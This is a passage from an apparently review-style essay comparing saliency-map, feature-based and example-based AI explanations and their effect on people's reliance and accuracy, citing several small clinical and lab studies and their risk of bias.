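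The evidence on saliency maps is less favourable but comes from larger studies. Among 35 neurosurgeons, an AI's prediction raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. In an emergency department, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses when they received an AI's output with a Grad-CAM map.

Small studies produce more erratic results, and Haag found larger benefits in studies with a higher risk of bias. Example-based methods may therefore be ahead partly because the research on them is weaker. Ud Din and colleagues rate most of the studies in their review as having a high risk of bias, often because fewer than ten clinicians took part. They also caution that the studies differ too much in design and measurement to support firm conclusions about which method is best.

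### Different displays under the name "examples"

Outside medicine, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared feature-based and example-based explanations on a text task and a tabular-data task. They asked 26 people to think aloud as they decided whether to follow an AI. Feature-based explanations scored how much each feature contributed to the prediction. With these, people decided no better than they did without AI, and they over-relied on the AI when it was wrong. Examples reduced over-reliance, and people using them did better than either people or the AI alone.

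The recordings suggest why. Chen and colleagues identified three ways in which people came to override the AI:

- They had a strong hunch about the answer that conflicted with the AI's prediction.
- They knew enough about the features to find the explanation unconvincing.
- They sensed that the AI was unreliable in this kind of case.

Feature scores interfered with people's own first impression of a case more than examples did. Examples also helped people form new ideas about which features mattered and recognize when a prediction was unreliable.

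That warning depended on the display giving both the AI's prediction and the true label for each of two similar training examples. People could therefore see if the AI had misjudged a similar case. A comparable baggage display might show a pair of pliers that the classifier had once labelled "wrench". Wang and colleagues also showed two examples in their baggage experiment, but both were real wrenches, so people could not see such a mistake.

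The study is small, and Chen and colleagues describe its numerical analysis as exploratory. Many participants worked in technology, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. Thinking aloud may also have made participants consider the explanations more carefully than they would at work. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did less than feature-based explanations to promote appropriate reliance, and they note that such studies differ in their tasks, data and kinds of example.

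The choice of examples can affect people's accuracy even when the task stays the same. In the bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (2023), people were right about ten percentage points more often when the five photographs came from five species instead of one. A reviewer who grouped both displays as "example-based" would average the two results and lose this difference.
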